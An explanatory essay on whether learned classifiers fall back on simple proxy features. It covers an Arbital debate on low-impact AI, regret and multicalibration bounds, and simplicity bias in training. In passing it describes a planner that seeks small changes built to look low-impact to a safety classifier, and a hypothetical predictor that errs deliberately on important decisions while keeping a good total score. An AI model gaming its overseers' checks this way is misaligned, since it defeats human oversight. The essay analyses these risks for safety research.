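# Do learned classifiers fall back on simple correlated features when the target concept is hard?

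## What is the fallback argument?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A spam filter, for example, sorts emails into "spam" and "not spam". Engineers usually train a classifier instead of writing its sorting rule by hand. They collect examples, label each one with the right answer, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program so that its outputs match the labels more closely. The property that the labels record, here whether an email is spam, is the target concept.

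A feature is any property of the input that a classifier can respond to. Some features are simple, like the length of an email or the presence of the word "prize". Others take a lot of computation to extract, like whether the sender is lying. A simple feature that correlates with the target concept in the training data is a proxy for it. For example, a filter that responds only to "prize" may catch a fair amount of spam, although the word doesn't make an email spam.

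Many classifiers output a probability instead of a category. Training scores each output with a loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the right answer shrinks. The base rate is the share of cases in a group that have the target property. If 20% of all emails are spam, a classifier that can tell nothing about an email does best by outputting 20%. If the base rate is 70% among emails that contain "prize", a classifier that can detect the word does better by outputting 70% for those emails and less than 20% for the rest.

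All these figures are for a particular training distribution, which describes which inputs appear in the source of the training examples, how often, and with which labels. A distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the cases the classifier is used on, such as when spammers stop writing "prize".

Some target concepts are too complex for a given classifier to learn fully. The fallback argument is that if the classifier can still learn a proxy for the target, it should predict the target no worse than someone who knew only the proxy and the base rates that go with it.

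### The exchange on Arbital

The argument comes from the comments on *Low impact*, a page on Arbital, a now-defunct website for explaining mathematics and AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, created the page, which is about a hypothetical AI system that carries out a task and otherwise changes the world little. For example, if told to paint all cars pink, it should paint them and stop, rather than release self-replicating pink machines that keep spreading after the cars are done.

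One way to get this behaviour is to teach the system which changes are important, so that it avoids them. But "important" is a value-laden concept. Deciding whether a change is important takes a lot of information about what people want, and no short definition covers all the cases. A system that had learned the concept imperfectly might miss one disastrous kind of change. Yudkowsky proposed instead that the system avoid big changes of every kind. This should prevent most disasters, and "big" might have a simple core that a system could learn from a manageable amount of training.

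A commenter replied that this compared the low-impact approach with a straw man, since nobody has to list the important variables. The system could learn to predict whether a human, if asked, would call a change problematic, and avoid any change where the answer might be yes. If it predicts badly, it will be unsure about many changes, and sensible behaviour under that uncertainty might be cautious enough.

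Suppose the system cannot learn "important change" but can learn "big change". It can still use the rule "if a change is big, it might be important". If 1% of big changes are important, then according to the commenter, a reasonable learner that can learn "big change" will predict at least as well as if it gave every big change a 1% chance of being important. Used appropriately, such a learner should produce behaviour at least as good as that of a system that people had first taught a measure of impact and then set to avoid or flag whatever scored high on it.

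The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an argument of the same form elsewhere on Arbital, about a system whose task is to make a safe burrito. If people have a process they can run to judge whether something is a burrito, Christiano (2016) wrote, then any agent able to learn the concept "definitely a burrito" could use it to make definite burritos and earn a high reward. The existence of an easy concept therefore seemed to imply good behaviour, with no special work to make the system conservative. Both arguments infer how well a learner will perform from what it could do with a simple concept. Both also take the source of the labels for granted. In the low-impact case, the labels record what a human would say about a change, so any change the human misjudges will be labelled wrongly however good the learner is.

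### Hand-written measures and learned ones

The dispute was about where to put research effort. If the fallback argument is sound, nobody needs to write down a definition of impact, because a learner trained on human judgements will bring at least as much benefit as the definition could. The commenter also had other reasons for preferring learning: it had a better track record than working things out by hand, it would fit into existing systems without big design changes, and low impact did not seem to have a clean theoretical specification.

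The reply, presumably Yudkowsky's, since its writer offers to edit the page, gave two reasons for working on low impact explicitly. First, the limited systems that people will build may not be strong enough for anyone to assume they will learn all of it. Second, if low impact has an understandable core, people who understand it can check what a trained system has learned. Someone who blindly trains a system to flag dangerous things may get an unknown and peculiar generalisation that fails in an odd case, much as a particular pattern of static can fool an image classifier.

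Work on the hand-written route has since shown how much hides inside the word "big". Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to define a general concept of low impact that would stay safe even in a very powerful system. Their starting point was a comparison with the world as it would have been if nobody had ever switched the AI on. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, gave the common structure of the proposals that followed:

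R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the current state, R_spec is the designer's reward for the task, and b is a baseline state, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures the distance between the two states, and λ sets how heavily that distance counts against the agent. One choice of d is the average reduction in the number of states that can still be reached, so that irreversible changes receive a larger penalty.

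Each part of the formula has caused problems. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for an agent driving a car on a motorway. An agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, which saves it from falling, may then put the vase back to return the world to its baseline. In chaotic systems such as the weather, almost any action leads to a very different state, so the penalty applies to all actions alike. Lindner and colleagues attribute this last problem to the difference between how large an effect is and how bad it is. An agent that slightly alters the weather by moving around and one that sets off a hurricane may both have started a large chain of physical changes, but people care only about the hurricane.

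This matters for the fallback argument as well as its rival, because the argument is only as useful as its proxy. If "big" means "moves many atoms", nearly every change is big in the long run, so the base rate among big changes is the base rate among all changes, and knowing the proxy adds nothing. A more selective notion of "big" may need some of the information about human values that the proxy was supposed to avoid. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on several of these measures, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure free of human preferences would be quite difficult and perhaps impossible to build. Krakovna did not think this mattered much, since designers can put preferences into the measure, for instance in the weights on the options that an agent should keep open. But Krakovna also granted that such a measure may be no easier to obtain than a solution to learning human values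 in general. The commenter's premise that a learner can learn "big" but not "important" holds most clearly for crude notions of size, which are the least likely to help.

### A running example

A hypothetical dataset makes the argument easier to test. It contains 10,000 changes that an AI system might make to its surroundings, each labeled by a human as important or unimportant. Of these, 1,000 are big, and ten of the big changes are important, which matches the commenter's 1%. The comment gives no figure for small changes, so this example assumes that one of the 9,000 is important.

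| Group | Changes | Important | Constant guess | Proxy guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Small | 9,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The best prediction for a learner that cannot tell changes apart is the constant guess, which gives every change the overall base rate of 11 in 10,000, or about 0.1%. The proxy guess gives each change the base rate of its group, which is 1% for big changes and about 0.01% for small ones. A perfect classifier would output 100% for the eleven important changes and 0% for the others. According to the fallback argument, a learner that cannot reach perfection will still do at least as well as the proxy guess.

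The argument needs probabilities. If the answer must be yes or no, and only a probability above 50% counts as a yes, both guesses label all 10,000 changes "not important". Both are then right 99.89% of the time, but miss every important change. The proxy guess is better only because it distinguishes 1% from 0.01%, and that difference is lost when a system reports only its most likely answer.

### Four claims inside the argument

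The commenter moved from "able to learn 'big change'" to "behaviour at least as good" in a few sentences. The move depends on four separate claims:

1. Availability. Among the prediction rules that the learner can represent, there is one that gives big changes 1% and small changes 0.01%.
2. Training. A learner trained on labels for importance ends up with a rule that predicts no worse than that one.
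3. New data. The rule still predicts no worse on cases outside the training set.
4. Decisions. People or systems that act on predictions that are no worse get results that are no worse.

The availability assumption looks the safest. A learner that can compute whether a change is big only needs to assign a number to each of the two answers. But it must still be able to output a suitable probability, and to use its ability to compute size while working on a different task.

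The training claim requires more, because "able to learn" can mean two things. A learner given labels for size would see 1,000 positive examples among the 10,000 and could learn the concept directly. If the labels were for importance instead, it would see only eleven positive examples, ten of them big, and would have to discover from those few that size matters. Showing that a learner can learn size from size labels does not show that it will learn size from importance labels. The commenter uses the phrase "a reasonable learner" to cover this gap. Whether actual training procedures are reasonable in the required sense is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

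New data can come from the same mix of cases as the training set or from a different mix, which is harder to handle. The commenter recognised the harder case, and described the main shift of interest as the move from a weak agent that proposes dumb plans to a smarter one that proposes cleverer plans, some of them perhaps optimised to look low-impact. In the running example, a planner under pressure to avoid big changes would search among the small ones for whatever achieves its goal. The share of important changes among the small ones could then rise far above 0.01% while the classifier still output 0.01%. In another thread, Yudkowsky (2016) raised a related worry that a toy model might seem to learn a concept perfectly only because the test problems were the same as the training problems, which would leave the critical part of the assumption untested.

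The commenter's conclusion depends on people using the learner "appropriately". Operators with time to review 1,000 of the 10,000 changes would do well to use the proxy guess and review the big ones. They would see ten of the eleven important changes, whereas a random selection would contain about one. The reply on Arbital denied that people could check anywhere near enough of what such a system flagged.

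### A level of performance, whatever the method

The commenter claimed that the learner's predictions will be at least as good as a guess based on the proxy, which doesn't imply that the learner will use the proxy. A classifier could satisfy the claim without using size, provided it predicted equally well, and could fail it by relying on size but attaching badly wrong probabilities to it. Evidence that trained classifiers pick up simple features therefore bears on the argument only indirectly. The direct test is to compare how well their predictions score with how well a guess based on the simple feature would score.

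That does not rule out a problem the commenter raised unprompted. While trying to locate the disagreement, the commenter suggested two positions an opponent might hold. One was that a learner might be able to learn the proxy but still settle on another strategy that performs better in simple environments and generalises worse.

In the running example, suppose that 500 of the 10,000 changes took place in a laboratory, and that nine of the eleven important changes were among them. A classifier that outputs 1.8% for changes in the laboratory and 0.02% for changes elsewhere scores slightly better on the training set than the proxy guess does. If somebody then moves the delicate instruments to another room, location becomes a bad guide to importance, while size remains as good a guide as before. The classifier now does worse than the proxy guess, although its training went exactly as the argument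 requires.

The other position was that people might specify a measure of impact much more effectively than a system could learn one, because they could choose a measure that carries over to radically different situations. A formula for size does not depend on which room held the instruments during training, so it would still measure size correctly after the move and after many larger shifts. But size stops being a reliable guide to importance once a planner starts looking for small changes with large consequences, and no formula for size can prevent this.

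## Does learning theory guarantee that a learner does at least as well as the proxy guess?

Statistical learning theory, which studies how well a rule chosen on training examples will do on new ones, has a theorem of the kind the commenter needed. Under four conditions, a trained classifier's expected loss is at most a known margin above that of the proxy guess. But for a rare target such as "important change", the margin in the standard theorem can be a thousand times larger than the benefit of knowing the proxy.

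### The basic inequality

Training searches a set of functions, H. For a neural network, H contains every function the network can compute with some setting of its parameters. For any function h in H, let R(h) be its expected loss over the training distribution and R̂(h) its average loss on the n training examples. Call the learned function f and the proxy guess q.

Two quantities measure what can go wrong. The estimation error, ε_est, is the largest gap between R̂(h) and R(h) for any function in H. The optimisation error, ε_opt, is the amount by which f's training loss exceeds the lowest training loss in H. If q is in H, three steps connect f to q:

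1. R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + ε_est, by the definition of the estimation error.
2. R̂(f) ≤ R̂(q) + ε_opt, because the lowest training loss in H cannot be higher than q's.
3. R̂(q) ≤ R(q) + ε_est, again by the definition of the estimation error.

Put together, they give the guarantee:

R(f) ≤ R(q) + 2ε_est + ε_opt

The second step contains the commenter's intuition that a learner with more options than the proxy guess should not do worse. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) describes the general version as trivial: the lowest training loss in a set of functions is never higher than the lowest in a subset. The error terms account for extending this fact from the training sample to new cases. The third step adds no error on average over possible training samples, because q was fixed before the data were drawn and its average training loss therefore equals its expected loss on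 new cases. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) uses this to bound the expected excess loss by one generalisation term plus the optimisation error.

### What each condition requires

The first condition is that H contains the proxy guess, which is the availability claim from the previous section. A network that computes size as a 0 or a 1 can meet this condition by multiplying that value by 0.99% and adding 0.01%. If H contains only an approximation to the proxy guess, the theorem still holds with the approximation's loss in place of R(q).

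A larger H makes this condition more likely to hold, but *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) notes that it often raises the estimation error for a fixed number of examples, which makes the second condition, enough data, harder to meet. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, an introduction for AI safety researchers, explains that the estimation error is small when H has low Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in H can fit random labels. This is the case for a finite H if the logarithm of its size is moderate, and for an H with a moderate number of parameters. Large neural networks often have too many parameters for such bounds to be useful. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) remarks that current bounds seem too loose to explain how well many networks perform in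 practice.

The third condition is successful optimisation. Engineers can rarely measure ε_opt for a neural network, because they do not know the lowest training loss it could reach. But the fallback argument requires less than the theorem. If f's training loss is no higher than q's, the second step holds with ε_opt set to zero, however far f is from the best function in H. An engineer who knows the proxy can compute and compare both training losses. When computing time is the bottleneck, rough optimisation on all the data can even give a lower expected loss than precise optimisation on part of it, according to an analysis by Bottou and Bousquet that *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* summarises.

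Finally, the theorem assumes that the new cases come from the training distribution. R(f) and R(q) are averages over that distribution, so the theorem no longer applies once the instruments in the earlier example leave the laboratory.

### The running example under three scores

The guarantee's usefulness depends on how much the proxy guess improves on the constant guess, which varies with the loss function. The table compares the two guesses on the 10,000 changes in the running example, eleven of which are important.

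| Score | Constant guess | Proxy guess | Gain per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers at a 50% threshold | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Squared error, total | 10.99 | 10.90 | 0.000009 |
| Log loss, total | 124 bits | 95 bits | 0.003 bits |

Since the two guesses tie under plain accuracy, a classifier that never flags anything satisfies the theorem for that loss.

Squared error is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1). For a big change that is important, the squared error is about 0.98 under the proxy guess and about 0.998 under the constant guess. Both are close to the maximum of 1, so raising the stated probability from 0.1% to 1% barely reduces the error.

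Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, measured here in bits (base 2). For each important big change, the log loss is 6.6 bits under the proxy guess and 9.8 under the constant guess. For the important small change, it is 13.1 bits under the proxy guess and 9.8 under the constant guess. The 9,989 unimportant changes together add about 16 bits to either total. Overall, the proxy guess reduces log loss by 23% relative to the constant guess, but reduces squared error by less than 1%.

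The location classifier from the previous section, which ignores size, scores about 92 bits.

### How much data the guarantee needs

For losses between 0 and 1, the worst-case estimation error is on the order of 1/√n times a factor that grows with the complexity of H. With 10,000 examples, 1/√n is 0.01. The proxy guess's gain in squared error is 0.0000088 per case, more than a thousand times smaller.

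With an estimation error of 0.01 and perfect optimisation, the theorem guarantees that f's expected squared error is at most 0.02 above the proxy guess's. A classifier that gave every change a 10% chance of being important, about 90 times the true rate, would be within that bound, because its error would be only 0.01 above the proxy guess's. It would take about 13 billion examples to bring 1/√n below the gain.

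Log loss helps somewhat. It has no upper limit, because a classifier that gives 0% to a change that turns out to be important has an infinite loss, so the standard theorem requires a minimum predicted probability. If that minimum is 1 in 100,000, the largest possible loss is 16.6 bits, and the estimation error at 10,000 examples is of order 0.17 bits, still about 60 times the gain of 0.003 bits.

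The 1/√n rate allows for losses that vary as much as possible. When the target is rare and the predictions are sensible, nearly every case has a loss close to zero, so sharper bounds are available. If the best function in H has a small expected loss L, the estimation error can shrink to around √(L/n), and under further conditions to around 1/n. In the running example, these are about 0.0003 and 0.0001 for squared error. Both are larger than the gain, even before including the factor for the complexity of H.

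Much of the difficulty comes from how large H is. If the size of the change is fixed in advance as the feature to use, the learner only has to estimate two numbers, the base rate among big changes and the base rate among small ones. A direct calculation shows that, with 10,000 examples, its squared error exceeds the proxy guess's by about 0.000001 per case on average, a ninth of the gain. So 10,000 examples are enough to use the proxy when it is given in advance, but they may not be enough to pick it out from a vast number of other features when only eleven examples are positive.

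People who know the proxy can also avoid the worst-case bound by scoring the trained classifier and the proxy guess on fresh cases. This test is noisy too, because important big changes are rare. In another 10,000 changes, their number would typically differ from ten by about three. Each one adds 3.2 bits to the proxy guess's lead over the constant guess, so the measured lead would vary by about ten bits around the expected 29.

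### Guarantees for any sequence of cases

Online learning theory drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. Cases arrive one at a time, and for each one the learner states a probability, sees the outcome, incurs a loss and updates. An adversary may choose the cases. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single function in H on the same sequence, and a good algorithm keeps regret low on every sequence.

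Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control* recommends using online guarantees to state what a good predictor can do. The essay says that guarantees for a fixed distribution are more or less impossible to use rigorously in realistic settings, because the cases a learner meets after training normally come from a different distribution. It adds that the regret for prediction can be as small as the logarithm of the number of functions in H.

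For log loss the proof takes a few lines. Suppose H contains N rules, one of them the proxy guess. The learner gives each rule a weight of 1/N and predicts with the weighted average of their probabilities. After each outcome, it multiplies each rule's weight by the probability that the rule gave to that outcome, and rescales the weights to add up to one. The probability that this mixture gives to the whole sequence of outcomes is then the plain average of the N probabilities that the rules give to it. This average is at least 1/N times the proxy guess's probability. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives:

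total log loss of the mixture ≤ total log loss of the proxy guess + log₂ N

With a million rules, log₂ N is 20 bits, so the mixture's total on the running example is at most 115 bits, below the constant guess's 124. The bound stays below the constant guess's total until N reaches about 400 million. So at least one learner provably benefits from the proxy with only eleven positive examples, even though it has to find the proxy among a million candidates. Starting with larger weights on simple rules improves the bound further. If the proxy guess starts with a weight of one in a thousand, the mixture's total is at most 10 bits above the proxy guess's, however many complicated rules share the remaining weight.

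A neural network trained in the usual way is not such a mixture, so the bound does not automatically apply to it. The bound also assumes that the learner can score every rule after every case, which is true if a human labels each change. If humans label only the changes that the system flags, the learner cannot score its other rules on the rest. According to Arbital, when a learner must try an option to find out how good it is, regret typically grows in proportion to the number of options rather than to its logarithm.

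A limitation that matters more for safety is that low regret restricts the sum of the errors but not when they occur. With a million rules, the 20 spare bits would allow the learner to give one important big change a probability of 1 in 100 million, where the proxy guess gives it 1%, as long as it matched the proxy guess on everything else. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* makes the same point about a pivotal decision. If the learner has seen nothing similar before, it may make its one permitted error on that decision.

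The essay on Arbital describes a more extreme case, in which a predictor is far better than humans at some trivial detail. Each success on the detail raises the predictor's total score relative to the human-level rules it is compared with. It could then give a completely wrong answer whenever a decision is important and still have a total as good as the best rule's. The essay calls this behaviour very unnatural, but the regret bound does not rule it out.

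One response is to find cases on which the remaining rules disagree and ask a human about them. But according to *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, H may contain many rules that each differ from the correct one on a single input, so each question eliminates only one of them. Another response is to let the learner ask for help before it acts. In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) observe that most regret guarantees for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting, assume that the agent can recover from every error. They prove that in their setting any algorithm that avoids irreparable errors by asking for help also has low regret.

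### Multicalibration: the right average in every group

Arbital also proposes a stricter comparison, which measures a predictor against simple modifications of itself as well as against a fixed list of rules. One such modification is the same predictor with a human overruling it on important decisions. The predictor falls short if an easy modification would lower the loss. The essay calls this approach unsatisfying, but research on algorithmic fairness has since produced a precise theory of a closely related idea.

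The stricter comparison can catch an error that the location classifier makes on big changes, the group that the proxy picks out, even though the classifier beats the proxy guess overall. If big changes are as common in the laboratory as elsewhere, the classifier gives them an average probability of 0.11% of being important, but 1% of them are. Adding 0.89 percentage points to its output for every big change would lower its squared error.

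Calibration requires that, among all the cases given 1%, about 1% turn out positive. Multicalibration requires this within each of a large collection of overlapping groups as well. Błasiok and colleagues define it through auditors, functions c that look at a case x and the prediction f(x) and return a number between −1 and 1. With y for the outcome, a predictor f is multicalibrated up to an error γ if every auditor in the collection satisfies:

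|E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ

An auditor that returns 1 for big changes and 0 for others checks the average forecast among big changes. Errors are averaged over all cases, so a group's error counts in proportion to its size, and small groups get weaker protection. The location classifier's violation is 0.0089 × 0.1, or 0.00089.

If "big" is the only group, the proxy guess is multicalibrated. For a small, fixed collection of groups, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) gives the general method of sorting cases by the groups they belong to and predicting the observed average for each combination of groups. Multicalibration thus extends the proxy guess from one known proxy to many at once, and nobody has to specify which of them matter.

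*Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Garg, Jung and colleagues, 2023) cites an equivalent condition that is even closer to the fallback argument. For many natural classes of functions, f is multicalibrated exactly when, among the cases to which f gives any probability v, no function in the class has a lower squared error than the constant v. In the running example, knowing the size of a change would not help anyone improve on a multicalibrated predictor's forecasts, even among the changes that it gave 0.1%. The basic inequality guarantees only that the total loss is no worse than the proxy guess's, so a gain in one group may hide a failure in another, which multicalibration rules out up to γ.

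### Whether ordinary training produces it

Błasiok and colleagues proved that minimising the loss is almost always enough to make a large network multicalibrated. Let k be the number of units (a network's elementary computing elements) that an auditor may use, and let α be any positive number. For all but at most (k + 2)/α network sizes n, every n-unit network whose expected squared loss is within ε of the lowest possible for that size is multicalibrated against all k-unit auditors, with γ = √(α + ε). The result extends to log loss and holds even if the network cannot represent the target concept.

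The proof starts from the correction applied to the location classifier above. If an auditor finds a violation larger than γ, adding a multiple of the auditor's output to the prediction lowers the squared error by more than γ². The corrected predictor is also a network, with n + k + 2 units. So if a network is close to the best of its size and still has such a violation, k + 2 extra units must lower the best possible loss by more than α. The best loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size, so drops that large can happen at no more than (k + 2)/α sizes.

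Simpler models can fail because correcting one may produce a different kind of model. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed curve, and even the logistic model with the lowest expected loss may not be calibrated. If the proxy is one of the inputs, minimising the loss makes the average forecast for big changes correct. But forecasts within that group can still be wrong, for example too high for the changes the model rates as most likely to be important and too low for the rest.

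The theorem is also weak for rare targets. Suppose 100 units can recognise a big change. Excluding a violation as large as the location classifier's requires α below 0.0000008, and the formula then allows about 129 million exceptional sizes. In the running example, a network that always outputs zero has an expected squared error of only 0.0011. The best loss therefore has much less room to fall, which reduces the count from the same proof to about 140,000. Adding a small penalty for size to the training loss removes the exceptions, since the procedure then selects a size at which extra units would reduce the loss only slightly.

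The other assumptions are harder to meet. The theorem concerns expected loss, which amounts to having unlimited data, and it assumes that training comes close to the best network of its size. It does not cover gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that engineers use to train networks. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that optimising neural networks automatically makes them fair.

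Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, tested ordinary training on census records, photographs of faces, images of skin lesions and online comments. They report that loss minimisation alone often failed to produce multicalibration, and that adding a second stage reliably fixed this. The second stage fits a collection of small decision trees that take the first model's output and each case's group membership as inputs. In the running example, that would mean giving the second stage the size of every change as an input. The second stage takes little computation, but somebody has to know the proxy. There are many more measurements of how well calibrated trained networks are in practice, which is a separate question.

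### Omniprediction: one predictor for many losses

Another weakness of the basic inequality is that it concerns only the training loss, and people who act on the predictions may care about a different loss. Someone who loses 200 times as much by missing an important change as by checking an unimportant one should check every change with more than about a 0.5% probability of being important. They would check all the big changes if they used the proxy guess, but nothing if they used the constant guess. A classifier trained for plain accuracy would not provide the probabilities they need.

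Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, introduced a guarantee that covers many losses at once. An omnipredictor is a single predictor p that competes with every function in a class H on every loss ℓ in a family. For each loss, a fixed rule k_ℓ turns the stated probability into the action that would be best if the probability were true, like the 0.5% threshold above. The requirement is that, for every ℓ in the family and every h in H:

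E[ℓ(y, k_ℓ(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, h(x))] + ε

Gopalan and colleagues proved that a predictor multicalibrated for H is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that do not change too steeply. These include squared error and losses that grow in proportion to the error but weigh misses and false alarms differently. So for any of these losses, a multicalibrated predictor does at least as well as any rule in H, up to ε, even if the loss becomes known only after training. The result does not extend to every non-convex loss.

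This broader guarantee requires little extra data. Earlier general methods needed on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ examples. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, reduced this to about 1/ε², the same as for minimising a single loss, and found a matching result for online learning. Their predictors were randomised, so two identical cases could receive different probabilities. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, removed the randomness without needing more data, apart from logarithmic factors.

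Multicalibration needs more examples than plain calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that it takes about 1/ε³ examples once the number of groups grows even slowly as ε shrinks. Plain calibration takes about 1/ε², which a constant predictor achieves by outputting the overall average. For an error of 0.001, leaving out constants and logarithms, multicalibration takes a billion examples and plain calibration takes a million. Even when an adversary picks the cases, omniprediction regret can grow as slowly as √T over T cases, which matches its 1/ε² rate for a fixed distribution. Plain calibration error must grow faster in that setting, and *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) cites a lower bound of order T^0.544 for it.

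Omniprediction is easier to achieve partly because it is a weaker guarantee. In *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) proved that an omnipredictor can be wrong even about the overall base rate. Suppose that half of all cases are positive, according to a pattern so complex that no function in H correlates with it. A constant forecast of 50% then does about as well as anything in H. A predictor that gives 100% to every positive case and 50% to every negative one is never worse than that constant on any case, so it is also an omnipredictor. But its average forecast is 75%, when 50% of cases are positive.

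A predictor can therefore satisfy the fallback argument for a whole family of losses and still give unreliable probabilities. To rule this out, Casacuberta and colleagues use a stronger condition called loss outcome indistinguishability. It requires that a predictor's advantage over each rule in H be about the same on real outcomes as on outcomes simulated from the predictor's own probabilities. They proved that, for common losses, any predictor that meets this condition satisfies a form of calibration and has nearly the right average in the groups that the rules and losses define.

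## Do neural networks learn the simple feature first, and when do they move to the hard one?

During training, a neural network typically matches the constant guess first, then comes to resemble a simple rule, and fits complex structure last. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use simple functions of the input before, or instead of, complex ones. Learning simple functions first supports the fallback argument, because a network that learns the proxy before the target concept will at some point predict about as well as the proxy guess. How far it gets beyond that point depends on how long it trains and how many examples it has. Most experiments follow one network through a single training run. A theory from 2026 instead predicts which rule a fully trained network learns from a dataset of a given size.

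### The constant guess comes first

Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, trained networks to attach several labels to each of eight kinds of input. Some labels applied to many inputs and others to few. Under squared error, the best constant guess is the average of the labels. Early in training, the outputs moved towards this average for every input, and they differed between inputs only later. This happened in simple linear networks and in convolutional networks, a standard design for images, trained on handwritten digits. In the running example, a network early in training would give each of the 10,000 changes about 0.1%.

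Part of the cause is the bias term, a number that a unit adds to its output whatever the input. Every training example adjusts these terms, so the error that all the examples share shrinks fastest. Rubruck and colleagues proved that linear networks with bias terms always learn the constant guess first when the data have a certain symmetry. Similarity between inputs has the same effect, because an adjustment made for one image also shifts the output for images that resemble it. The constant stage disappeared when the researchers both removed the bias terms and rearranged the digits so that images of different digits no longer overlapped. The stage is therefore not inevitable, but it is common because most image datasets contain such similarities.

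People showed a similar early bias. Over three days, volunteers learned which plants went with which planets, and at first they chose the most widely shared plants too often.

### Near-linear rules, then complex ones

The next stage often resembles a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's success such a classifier explains. Write F for the network's answers, L for the linear classifier's answers and Y for the correct labels. The mutual information I(F; Y) is the number of bits that F reveals about Y. The conditional version, I(F; Y | L), is the number of bits that F adds for someone who already knows L. The part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains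 is then:

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

Until the network matched the linear classifier's accuracy, μ stayed close to I(F; Y), so the linear classifier explained most of what the network had learned. One task divided the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into two groups of five. When the network matched the linear classifier's accuracy on this task, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance, whereas a random classifier of equal accuracy would have explained 31%. The network therefore classified largely the same photographs correctly as the linear classifier did.

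The researchers repeated the analysis using convolutional networks of two, four and six layers, instead of the linear classifier, to explain the progress of an 18-layer network. Each smaller network at first explained nearly all of the 18-layer network's performance, then a smaller share as the larger network improved. When the 18-layer network matched the six-layer network's accuracy, the six-layer network explained 72% of the larger network's performance, compared with 40% for a random classifier of the same accuracy. The stages overlapped more for the four- and six-layer networks than for the simpler models.

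The large network was trained until it fitted every example, but the linear classifier's contribution to its performance on new images did not shrink. This is close to what the fallback argument requires, at least for new cases from the training distribution. But the tasks had two classes of similar size and the measure used only yes-or-no answers, so the result does not show that a network would keep the difference between 1% and 0.01% for a rare target such as "important change".

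Another way to define simplicity is by the statistics of the data. The simplest statistics are averages, such as each pixel's mean brightness across photographs of birds. Covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, come next, followed by patterns among three or more pixels. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) reported that networks use means and covariances before these higher-order patterns.

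In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested this by changing photographs from one CIFAR-10 category as little as possible until their pixel means and covariances matched those of another category. An edited aeroplane might have the pixel statistics of a bird but still look like an aeroplane. A network that ignored these statistics would almost never call it a bird, and one that guessed at random would do so 10% of the time. Early in training, every model they tested assigned the edited images to the new category much more than 10% of the time. One type of network reached over 40% after about 1,000 training steps. By the end of training, the rate had often fallen below 10%. Model size made little difference.

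Language models followed a similar course. Belrose and colleagues tested copies of the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. They used artificial text that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words) or only those of adjacent pairs. Performance peaked first on the single-token text. On both kinds of text, the loss fell for the first 64 to 256 steps, rose until about step 1,000 and then fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute the final fall to in-context learning, in which a model picks up the statistics of a text while processing it.

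These results need not contradict the finding that networks retain the simple classifier, because a network can stop using a simple rule and still keep the accuracy the rule gave it. Nakkiran and colleagues tested ordinary images, on which simple and complex rules mostly agree, whereas the edited images made them disagree.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on digits whose colour correlated with the label. Colour served as a shortcut, meaning that a decision rule based on it works on the training distribution but fails where colour no longer predicts the label. The networks picked up colour quickly, and the shape of the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images made the networks rely more on colour, although the noise carried no information about the label. Using fewer examples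 in each training step made them rely less on colour.

### People learn the rule before its exceptions

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort drawings of bugs into "good" and "bad". The bugs differed in body pattern, antennae and wings, with two versions of each, giving eight possible bugs. One feature was enough to classify six of them, and the other two were exceptions. Each person had 240 attempts, in five blocks of 48, with feedback after each one.

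The researchers inferred each person's strategy from their answers. Among the 63 people who saw rule bugs and exceptions mixed at random throughout, 47.6% followed the simple rule alone in the third block, and 25.4% followed both the rule and its exceptions. People who had been using the rule alone switched to following both in the next block 30.4% of the time, compared with 11.5% for people who had been doing something else, such as answering at random.

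The experiment also shows that the rule raised people's overall accuracy but made them worse than chance on the exceptions. Someone who applies the rule perfectly classifies 75% of the bugs correctly but gets every exception wrong, whereas someone who flips a coin gets half of all bugs and half of the exceptions right. In the first block, people classified only 44% of the exceptions correctly.

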